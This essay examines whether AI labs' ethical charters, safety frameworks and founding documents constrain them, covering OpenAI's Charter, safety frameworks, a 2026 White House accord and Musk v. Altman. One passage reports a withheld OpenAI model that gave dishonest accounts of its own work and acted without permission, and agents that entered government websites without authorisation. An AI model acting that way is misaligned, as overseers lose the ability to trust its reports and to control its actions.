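# Ethical charters and safety from the start in AI development, and how far they constrain labs

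## What are AI ethical charters, and when do they constrain a lab?

An AI ethical charter is a published statement of the values or rules that an organisation says will govern how it develops artificial intelligence. Companies, universities, professional bodies and governments have all written them. The charters with the most at stake come from the handful of companies, known in the field as labs, that build frontier models. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

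A lab can publish a charter easily, but keeping to it may mean giving up a launch or a contract. Critics have long suspected that many companies never intended to go that far. They use the term ethics washing for publishing ethical commitments to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Scholars of organisations use a more neutral term, decoupling, for a gap between formal policy and daily practice, which can open without anyone meaning to deceive. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) describes such a gap, drawing on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics, mostly in or around technology companies. They reported that product launches came first, that managers' targets left ethics out, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships ethics staff relied on. A charter's existence is therefore weak evidence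 of what a lab does, and the lab's particular decisions are better evidence.

### Five kinds of document

People use "charter", "principles" and "policy" loosely, for documents that work quite differently.

A mission or charter in the narrow sense states what an organisation is for. The usual example is the OpenAI Charter of 2018, in which OpenAI states that its primary duty is to humanity.

A list of principles has more to do with how products should behave. Google published one in 2018, with headings that included accountability to people, privacy and scientific excellence. How far such principles constrain Google depends largely on the word "appropriate", which it applied to human direction and control in 2018 and applies to human oversight in its current list. Someone at Google will normally decide what is appropriate in a given case.

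A safety framework is a lab's published policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. The best-known is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023 and has revised many times since (Anthropic, 2026). Frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this logic as "if-then". For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, the developer adds security measures, limits on use and real-time monitoring. Some frameworks also contain a stop condition, a stated circumstance in which the lab will pause, delay or withhold a model. According to the report's summary of OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI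 must halt further development until the safeguards are good enough.

Pledges to governments are usually short and voluntary. On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). It carries no penalties, and according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

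The last type of charter is the legal document that sets up the company, its articles or certificate of incorporation. Few people outside the legal department read it, but it has legal force from the day it is filed. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes the purpose in OpenAI's articles, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches or exceeds people across most work) benefits all of humanity, and not to serve "the private gain of any person". A founder who wants a for-profit company with a purpose beyond profit can form a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both PBCs.

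These documents differ in practice in who can act on a breach. Anyone can complain that a company has betrayed its mission or principles, and staff can resign over it. If a company breaks a pledge to a government, the government can respond with regulation. Directors have legal duties under the founding instrument, and state attorneys general may have supervisory powers over it, though how far those duties and powers extend is disputed.

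### From design to release

A commitment can only matter when somebody still has a choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages, which overlap in practice.

The lab first chooses a design and a budget, then collects and filters training data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine it with worked examples and with rewards for good outputs. They test the model between rounds of refinement, including by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack it to find failures. Engineers then build the model into a product, often with filters that block harmful requests or answers. The lab may use the system internally before offering it to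 customers. After release, the lab monitors use and issues updates.

A commitment could constrain a lab at several of these points, but complying is much harder at some than at others. Before pre-training, the lab has not yet spent the money, and it can decline to start, choose a smaller model, or leave dangerous material out of the data. After testing, it has already paid for the computing, and a rival may be about to launch. Most safety frameworks apply at this stage because they depend on test results. The lab also makes a separate decision about using the model internally, which outsiders seldom see. At release, it decides on the date, the safeguards and who gets access. It also decides whether to let people download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which nobody can recall afterwards. Once a model is on sale, the lab can only restrict it or withdraw it.

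### What counts as constraint

A charter constrains a lab when the lab does something it would not have done without the commitment. The definition is deliberately narrow. A company that publishes a rule and then acts in line with it has complied, but it may have been going that way already. Evidence for constraint comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. A decision reversed. The lab had settled on a release, a contract or a training run and then abandoned it. The earlier plan shows what would otherwise have happened.
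2. A decision delayed. The lab went ahead, but later than it had intended, and the lost time had a cost.
3. A decision altered in detail. The model came out more or less as planned, with extra safeguards or narrower access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has examples from 2025, when several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a capability threshold and added heightened safeguards as a precaution.
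4. A decision only described in the charter's language. The announcement invokes the lab's values, and nothing shows that the lab chose differently because of them.

Even a reversal needs evidence linking it to the commitment. OpenAI's handling of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows why both the reversal and the link are hard to establish. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, says that OpenAI planned an October debut and then dropped the release. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) also treats the decision as final. But Beaumont (2026) calls it a delay in an Associated Press report on the same announcement, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The case would belong in the top grade if the release was cancelled, but in the second if it was only delayed.

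The evidence for the earlier plan, at least, is good. A launch was days or weeks away, and OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference, where it had launched products before. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also gave the Journal specific reasons. She said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission.

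The episode is strong evidence that a safety judgement changed a release, but much weaker evidence that a written commitment did. Jain spoke of a "bar" for safety and alignment (how well a model does what people want of it), and a company can have a bar without a charter. OpenAI was also under other pressures. Its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had entered government websites without authorisation. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and its president was due at the White House the next day.

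### Why the counterfactual is hard to observe

Nobody can directly observe what a lab would have done without its charter, and some features of AI labs make this even harder to work out.

A lab may obey a rule that requires no change in what it does. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to the large labs, makes this complaint about the White House accord, arguing that every signatory already operated all four layers of control. If so, even perfect compliance would not show that the accord constrained anyone. The complaint is probably slightly overstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including all six signatories, and gave seven of the twelve zero for the involvement of internal auditors. Only six of the twelve had not signed the accord, so at least one signatory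 had no written commitment on internal auditors, a measure close to the accord's second layer. That signatory may still have had internal auditors without mentioning them. The accord could have changed something there, but its text and signatures don't show whether it did.

Projects that a lab drops early leave no public trace. Suppose an engineer proposes training a model on detailed virology data, a colleague points to the company's policy, and the engineer drops the idea. The policy has constrained the lab at the stage when changing course takes the least effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how labs develop, test and safeguard their most advanced models, especially those used only internally. The public record therefore misses some real constraint. It can also make a lab look constrained when it has only complied with rules that were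 easy to follow, and there is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

Hedged wording also makes it harder to tell whether a policy constrains a lab. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. A lab that has promised only to consider a pause can continue without breaking its promise. Labs can also pause voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to stop development even where its policy does not require it, so a pause there would not by itself show that the policy had caused it.

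Written commitments also don't closely match what labs do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, about their own scores, that a careful lab may write little down and a careless one may write a great deal. Outsiders mostly learn of small breaches when a company volunteers them. In October 2024, Anthropic reported, among other lapses, that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. That may well be right, but it also means that the company changed the rule to fit its practice, so the rule did not constrain it.

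Better evidence that a charter constrained a lab would include a plan that predates the decision, a visible loss to the lab, and a record of someone inside it citing the commitment as the reason. Comparing the lab with a rival that faced the same choice without the same commitment can also help, but labs differ in so many other ways that the comparison is rarely conclusive.

### What "safety from the start" claims

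Safety from the start means treating safety as an initial requirement instead of adding it before release. A lab can claim this about its own founding or, separately, about the design of a model.

As a claim about founding, "safety from the start" concerns an organisation's purpose, owners and first employees. OpenAI is an early example. Fortune (2026) reviewed the company's filings and found that its stated aims for 2016 and 2017 included helping the world build safe AI technology, free of any need to generate a financial return. The idea behind such language is that people who join for a purpose, under owners who cannot demand profit, will decide differently when safety becomes expensive. The weakness is that purposes can change. Fortune also reports an objection from a critic, Ebrahim, that the current missions of OpenAI's foundation and its commercial group do not explicitly mention safety,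 which will make it hard to hold either board accountable for it.

As a claim about building, "safety from the start" concerns the order of technical work. Google describes a process that brings in safety, security and ethics "from the earliest research stages" and continues after launch. For example, a lab could remove dangerous knowledge from the training data so that the model never learns it, instead of training on everything and adding a filter to the finished product. Engineers can test this version of the claim by building models both ways and comparing them, but no one can rerun a company's founding to make a similar comparison.

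A lab's founding purpose doesn't determine how early it works on safety. A company with an impeccable founding purpose might add its safeguards only in the last month of development, while an ordinary advertising business might filter its data from the first day.

### How the documents developed

The first charters were sets of principles. The Partnership on AI, an industry consortium, probably issued the first set in 2016, and many more followed in 2017 and 2018, including OpenAI's Charter and Google's list. By 2019 there were at least 84. They converged on a few themes, such as transparency, fairness and privacy. Early research was mostly about their content, because few organisations had used them long enough for anyone to study their effects.

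AI developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, starting with Anthropic. These frameworks moved from general values to stated conditions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised governments to publish their own frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year.

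Legislators then began to build on what the companies had written. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, followed in 2025 by a code of practice under which developers of the most advanced models can show compliance partly by giving the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act draws on the same frameworks. The White House accord of September 2026 returned to voluntary promises, though according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn them into law.

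## What do the charters promise, and how precisely?

### Common values, different meanings

Researchers have mostly studied AI charters by collecting them and counting the values they mention. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) did this for 84 documents, including the OpenAI Charter, Google's principles and a European charter on AI in courts. They identified eleven values. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60, and privacy in 47. Non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, also appeared in 60, and they counted safety under it. Only six documents mentioned solidarity, and no value appeared in all 84.

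The documents agreed much less on what these words meant. On transparency, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted disclosure of the system's limitations or the evidence for using it. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical solutions. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that assigned it variously named developers, designers, "institutions" and industry. Some of the values also conflict. For instance, removing bias may require larger and more varied datasets, while respecting privacy means giving people more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues found no clear guidance on which value should take priority in such cases.

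Only 24 of the 84 documents mainly addressed the issuer's own members or employees. Many of the others advised outsiders, and such advice can't constrain the organisation that publishes it.

Thilo Hagendorff published a smaller and more critical survey in 2020. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reports that the survey covered 21 documents and that accountability, privacy and justice each appeared in 77% of them. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* gives the number of documents as 22, which is probably right, since 17 out of 22 is 77% and no whole number out of 21 gives that percentage. Hagendorff complained that the guidelines neglected military uses of AI and long-term risks, and that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims".

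Corrêa and colleagues then collected 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted their contents into 17 groups of principles. The most common values were much the same as before, plus a group covering reliability, safety and security, which appeared in 78% of documents. Governments most often called for transparency, civil-society groups for fairness, and companies for reliability, arguably the value closest to ordinary product quality. Definitions still varied. The AI Forum of New Zealand defined fairness as AI systems not "unjustly" harming people, which leaves open what counts as unjust. The Internet Society linked fairness to economic and social opportunities for everyone.

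### How many documents provide for enforcement

Available counts suggest that very few AI ethics charters provide for oversight or enforcement. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, keeps an inventory of guidelines. Its *Ethical AI guidelines* (2019) covers 83 entries, of which 21 were voluntary commitments, quality seals or similar. Three of the 21 mentioned any form of oversight, although AlgorithmWatch allowed that others might have unpublished oversight. A year later, *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that the inventory had grown to more than 160 guidelines, ten of which had practical enforcement mechanisms.

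Corrêa and colleagues examined the legal force of 200 documents. They classed 98% as soft law, meaning guidance without legal obligation, though a company can still enforce such guidance on its own staff. They found that 4.5% proposed binding rules (a document could fall into both groups). Even among government documents, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules. Only 2% of all the documents contained practical tools for applying the principles.

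A more recent and much narrower survey, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), examines 13 documents issued between 2018 and 2025 by bodies such as the EU, the OECD and UNESCO. It identifies the EU's AI Act as the only regulatory instrument among them.

These figures describe the late 2010s better than the present, because nearly two-thirds of the documents in the 2023 survey date from 2017 to 2019, before any lab had published a safety framework. The surveys also give every document equal weight, so a start-up's page of bullet points counts as much as an intergovernmental agreement. But *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (2026) still repeats earlier critics' description of many guidelines as "toothless".

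### A test for a single clause

Counting values doesn't show how much a particular promise would demand of the organisation that made it. For that, it helps to take one clause at a time and ask five questions:

1. What triggers it?
2. What must the organisation then do?
3. Who decides whether the trigger has occurred?
4. Who can check?
5. What exit clause does it have? An exit clause is wording that lets an organisation suspend or revise its own commitment, for example if a competitor goes ahead.

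The first two matter most, because without a trigger and a required action nobody can say what a breach would look like.

The OpenAI Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This promise, usually called the stop-and-assist commitment, would be extremely expensive to keep. OpenAI made it because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions.

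The trigger includes a number, which is unusual for a charter. OpenAI wrote that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But it gave no method for estimating that chance and no criteria for calling a project value-aligned or safety-conscious, so OpenAI would judge for itself whether a competitor qualified. The other project must also be ahead. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites an August 2026 interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. A company that believes this is unlikely to conclude that another project will get there first, so the clause could go unused throughout the race that OpenAI feared.

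OpenAI's promise to "stop competing" could mean ending a training run, withdrawing a product or merely not starting the next model. "Assisting" could involve staff, computing power or research. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", which would also need the other project's consent. Euronews (2026) described this as a promise to put a stop to OpenAI's own models, which is more definite than anything in the charter.

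The Charter assigns the decision to "we", which in 2018 meant a non-profit. Since the restructuring of October 2025, "we" could mean either a foundation or a public benefit corporation, whose boards overlap almost entirely, and the Charter does not say which of them decides. It also gives outsiders no right to check. To do so, they would need to know how close both OpenAI and its rival were to AGI, and labs guard that information closely.

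There is no explicit exit clause, but OpenAI could avoid acting without openly breaking its word by disputing that a rival was safety-conscious, close enough, or ahead.

OpenAI has nonetheless cited the clause as a reason to trust the company. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it listed the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns among the features of its structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The restructuring removed the cap. The clause survives, but according to *Not For Private Gain*, OpenAI has given little public indication of how it now regards the clause.

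Many corporate principles contain far less that can be tested. For example, Corrêa and colleagues quote IBM's guide *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which says designers should align AI with the norms and values of their user group. This principle has no real trigger, because it applies whenever anyone designs anything. The designer decides what the users' norms are and whether the product fits them, and nobody is assigned to check. The principle has no exit clause and hardly needs one, because almost any product could satisfy it. It also covers only the users' norms. If a bank buys software to assess loans, the users are its loan officers, so a designer could follow the principle faithfully while ignoring the applicants.

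### What OpenAI's later texts changed

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist promise is not among them, and the page does not mention the Charter. Euronews reported the next day, under a heading about safety, that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Many other reports said the promise had been deleted.

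OpenAI did omit the promise from the new principles, but it did not remove it from the Charter. The Charter page on its website still contained the full clause in August 2026, with the same wording as an earlier copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Not For Private Gain confirmed in September 2026 that the Charter was still posted with the promise in it. (OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to publish the Charter.)

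OpenAI therefore had two published sets of principles and described each as guiding its work. On the Charter page, it describes the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. In a policy agenda dated 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) instead wrote that "five core principles" guided its work, and listed the new ones. OpenAI does not explain in the April principles or on the Charter page which set prevails if they conflict. The evidence shows at most that the promise was still formally in place in September 2026 and that OpenAI had stopped featuring it.

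In the closest passage of the new principles, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could involve a pause, and it covers more situations than the old clause because no rival has to be ahead. But the passage is a prediction, whereas the Charter's clause is a commitment. It also has no numerical trigger, and OpenAI could collaborate with a rival while still competing with it.

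Altman also included something close to a general exit clause. Under "adaptability", OpenAI expects to update its positions as it learns more, and might at times trade some empowerment for more resilience. Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. This is one of the more testable promises on the page, but the page itself falls short of it by not explaining why the stop-and-assist commitment was left out.

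The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings has changed more plainly. American charities describe their mission each year in a form for the Internal Revenue Service, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) traces the revisions. In 2023 OpenAI still aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, has a single sentence. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the filings year by year and shows that the mission became only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

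*OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of non-profits that Mint reprinted from The Conversation, describes the deletion as a significant shift and connects it with OpenAI's turn towards profit. The timing fits, but the new wording closely matches the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter, which also lacks "safely". However, OpenAI also promises in the Charter to try to build "safe and beneficial" AGI and devotes a section to long-term safety, whereas the 2024 mission statement is only one sentence long.

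The missing phrase about financial return may matter more than the missing adverb. Anyone arguing that OpenAI had put investors first could have quoted the old filing directly. The Charter has only a looser equivalent, a promise to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit.

### Charters from public institutions and research groups

Organisations that don't sell AI have written charters too, and what these can require depends largely on the authority behind them.

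The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018 through its commission on the efficiency of justice. The charter is meant for the public bodies and companies that design and deploy judicial AI tools. Under one of its five principles, user control, judges and other legal professionals should be able to review the data behind a result and should remain free to depart from that result in the case before them.

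This clause does better on the five questions than IBM's. A court's use of an AI tool is a recognisable trigger, and the required action is fairly concrete, since a system that hid its data or bound the judge to its result would breach it. The judge decides whether to depart from the result. Checking is weaker, because the charter encourages public and private bodies to review how they apply it, but a litigant who objected to a tool would normally have to rely on national law. The clause has no exit wording, but a justice ministry can disregard it without legal penalty because the charter is not binding.

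BigScience, a research collaboration of more than a thousand people coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, gave some of its values legal form. Its ethical charter set out values for the contributors themselves, such as openness and inclusivity. Under the licence for BLOOM, the language model the group released in 2022, people agree not to use the model for certain purposes, including giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must also pass on these restrictions.

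The charter could make requests of the people who built BLOOM, while the licence could impose requirements on outside users. Enforcing the licence is still difficult because people can run the model on their own computers, where BigScience cannot see whether they violate it.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in 2021, has the widest reach but little direct force. *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* lists proportionality, fairness and safety among the recommendation's ten principles. The recommendation also offers guidance to companies, but its policy demands are addressed to states, which are expected to report on what they have done. UNESCO cannot fine a state that does nothing or order a lab to withhold a model. The recommendation would bind a company only if a government turned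 it into law or made it a condition of a contract.

### Why principles work better in medicine

Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, where doctors and ethics committees weigh justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting a patient's autonomy. Those principles are also vague, so if they still guide doctors, vagueness alone can't be the problem with AI charters.

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt reviewed the output of AI ethics initiatives and earlier research on how principles work in medicine. He argued that AI development lacks the conditions that make principles effective in medicine. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) summarises four differences between the two fields.

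The first is a common goal. Doctors are supposed to put the patient's interests first, whereas AI developers answer to employers and customers whose interests may conflict with those of the people affected. Medicine also has a long professional history, which has produced clear accounts of a practitioner's duties, and methods for turning a principle into a decision about a particular case. Finally, it has professional accountability. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), summarizing Mittelstadt, says that legally backed institutions review whether medical bodies are putting patients first, and that AI ethics had no such institution.

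Without these supports, agreement on a word such as "fair" can conceal what Mittelstadt called "fundamental normative and political tensions". Everyone can sign because each signatory gives the word its own meaning. Jobin and colleagues reported similar findings the same year, including that the guidelines left it unclear who should enforce them.

Mittelstadt's argument applies with some force to the labs. OpenAI's Charter states a common goal in its duty to humanity, but humanity as a whole cannot lodge a complaint the way a patient can about a doctor. Part of the argument is out of date, since some governments have begun to attach legal duties to safety frameworks. But this arguably supports Mittelstadt's claim that principles are not enough on their own.

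The main defence of vague principles is that they give people something to appeal to. AlgorithmWatch criticises unenforced guidelines, but its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* includes a version of this argument. Once a company has publicly vowed to follow a guideline, its employees, advocacy groups and academics can try to hold it to that vow. AlgorithmWatch adds that if the company sets up no governance mechanism, it bears the burden of showing that it means what it wrote. Principles can also give developers inside a company a shared vocabulary for raising concerns. Haas and Gießler, however, wondered whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce might do more harm than having none.

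OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise gave critics something specific to ask about, because the Charter names an action that OpenAI would have to take. Eight years after the promise was published, Not For Private Gain asked whether OpenAI was still committed to it and what the company had done to prepare, and requested that the answers appear in OpenAI's first annual report on its mission. IBM's principle about user norms is much less useful to critics, since IBM could answer almost any question about it by describing its existing design process.

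## Can courts or attorneys general enforce a lab's founding mission?

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but a court will hear a claim only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it. Who has standing to enforce a lab's mission depends on whether the lab is a charity, what contracts it has signed, and what kind of company it is.

### Who can sue, and for what

A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and in the United States state attorneys general enforce that duty on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states can oversee it. In its agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) cites a state law that makes it primarily responsible for ensuring that charities follow their articles of incorporation, including out-of-state charities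 that hold assets in California.

A charity's directors can usually sue it for neglecting its purpose, but members of the public usually cannot, even if they stood to benefit from the charity. A donor normally has no say over money after giving it, but may have a claim if the gift was made for a specific purpose.

A charity can also change its plans more easily than its purpose. When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the Internal Revenue Service that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, saw nothing wrong with the later change of plans, because OpenAI had reported it on its annual tax returns.

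Under contract law, generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, along with anyone to whom they meant to give enforceable rights. Posting a charter on a company website does not normally create a contract with its readers, so a member of the public would have little hope of winning a suit against OpenAI for failing to stop competing with a rival and assist it.

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The board decides how to weigh them, as the scholar of nonprofits writing in Mint points out. Delaware law protects directors whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A board could therefore give the mission fairly little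 weight and stay within the law.

Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over this balance. In October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit held a 26% stake valued at $130 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). That values the whole company at $500 billion, so a 2% stake would have cost about $10 billion. If a company is listed on a major stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. Many more investors will therefore be able to sue if OpenAI goes public, but people who buy shares to make money rarely object to a board putting profit first.

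The public has no right to sue over the balance. Attorneys general have power over OpenAI's mission mainly because a charity still controls the company. Anthropic has never been controlled by a charity and relies instead on a trust that can elect directors.

### Musk v. Altman

The most direct attempt to make a court enforce a lab's founding mission came from a donor, Elon Musk. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put in $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk left the board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, also became a defendant.

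Musk's complaint began with 26 claims, including fraud, according to AI Law Wiki. He dropped the fraud claims days before the trial, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had postponed the claims about competition. The trial covered breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and an allegation that Microsoft had aided the breach. To prove the breach, Musk had to show that his dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust and that they had violated it by restructuring OpenAI. The unjust enrichment claim concerned what the two men had gained personally.

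Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's reorganisation and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up their gains, which reports put at between $134 billion and $180 billion. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, writes that the money was to go to a charitable trust.

OpenAI and Musk agreed to the judge's proposal to have a jury advise on liability and leave remedies for a separate phase (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). The judge would make the final decision on both.

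The trial opened in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes each side's case. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. He also questioned Brockman about a journal from OpenAI's early years, in which Brockman had written that setting up a commercial company without Musk would be "morally bankrupt". Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to fold it into Tesla. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations came without conditions, which would mean there was no trust to breach.

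The outcome depended instead on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that this period had expired long before he sued, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on this point before trial, because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

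On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day, saying there was substantial evidence for it and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". She issued her written order on 20 May, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

The jurors had instructions to stop if they found that Musk had filed his claims too late. Neither they nor the judge decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Microsoft had helped. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, still called the verdict "substantive" because, in his view, it meant that Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor. That may be a fair account of Musk's motives, but it is irrelevant to whether OpenAI kept to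 its mission.

The result shows that a short time limit is a poor fit for this sort of dispute, because a lab can move away from its purpose over many years. A donor who waits to see where it ends up may lose the right to sue over the first steps. California's attorney general has ten years to bring comparable actions.

The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He could not normally file one while other parts of the case were pending, so on 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of August 2026, Mondaq reported, the judge had not ruled on the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would struggle on appeal, because the jury's finding was about facts, which appeals courts are reluctant to revisit. The Ninth Circuit appeal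 in the headline of International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* is from a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets.

The rest of the case is mostly about competition between AI companies. In July the judge appointed R. David Proctor to mediate every claim without a final judgment. A settlement could therefore end the whole dispute before any court considers the mission.

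### The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage than Musk, because OpenAI wanted them not to oppose its restructuring. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit would no longer control the company. Not For Private Gain argued that, under that plan, only shareholders could have acted if the company grossly disregarded the mission.

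California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI for a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). His office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, and OpenAI completed its restructuring the next day. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection with largely the same conditions.

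Under the California agreement, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation and is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. It isn't always clear which issues count as safety issues. Delaying a model because it might help hackers clearly counts, but lobbying against a safety law might not, and Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering it. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the rule.

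The nonprofit holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell the business. But because the two boards overlap almost entirely, the directors mostly supervise themselves. The nonprofit's board can also decide to give up the Class N shares.

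OpenAI must also publish its Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions". It is probably a weaker concession than that suggests, because the duty is only to publish the Charter, and the Charter's stop-and-assist promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain says the promise would have to be there to bind the company legally. An attorney general could still cite the Charter as evidence of what the mission requires.

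Finally, the PBC must issue public reports "at least annually" that demonstrate its progress toward the mission. This goes further than Delaware law, which requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. But the agreement doesn't specify what the reports must contain or require an outside check.

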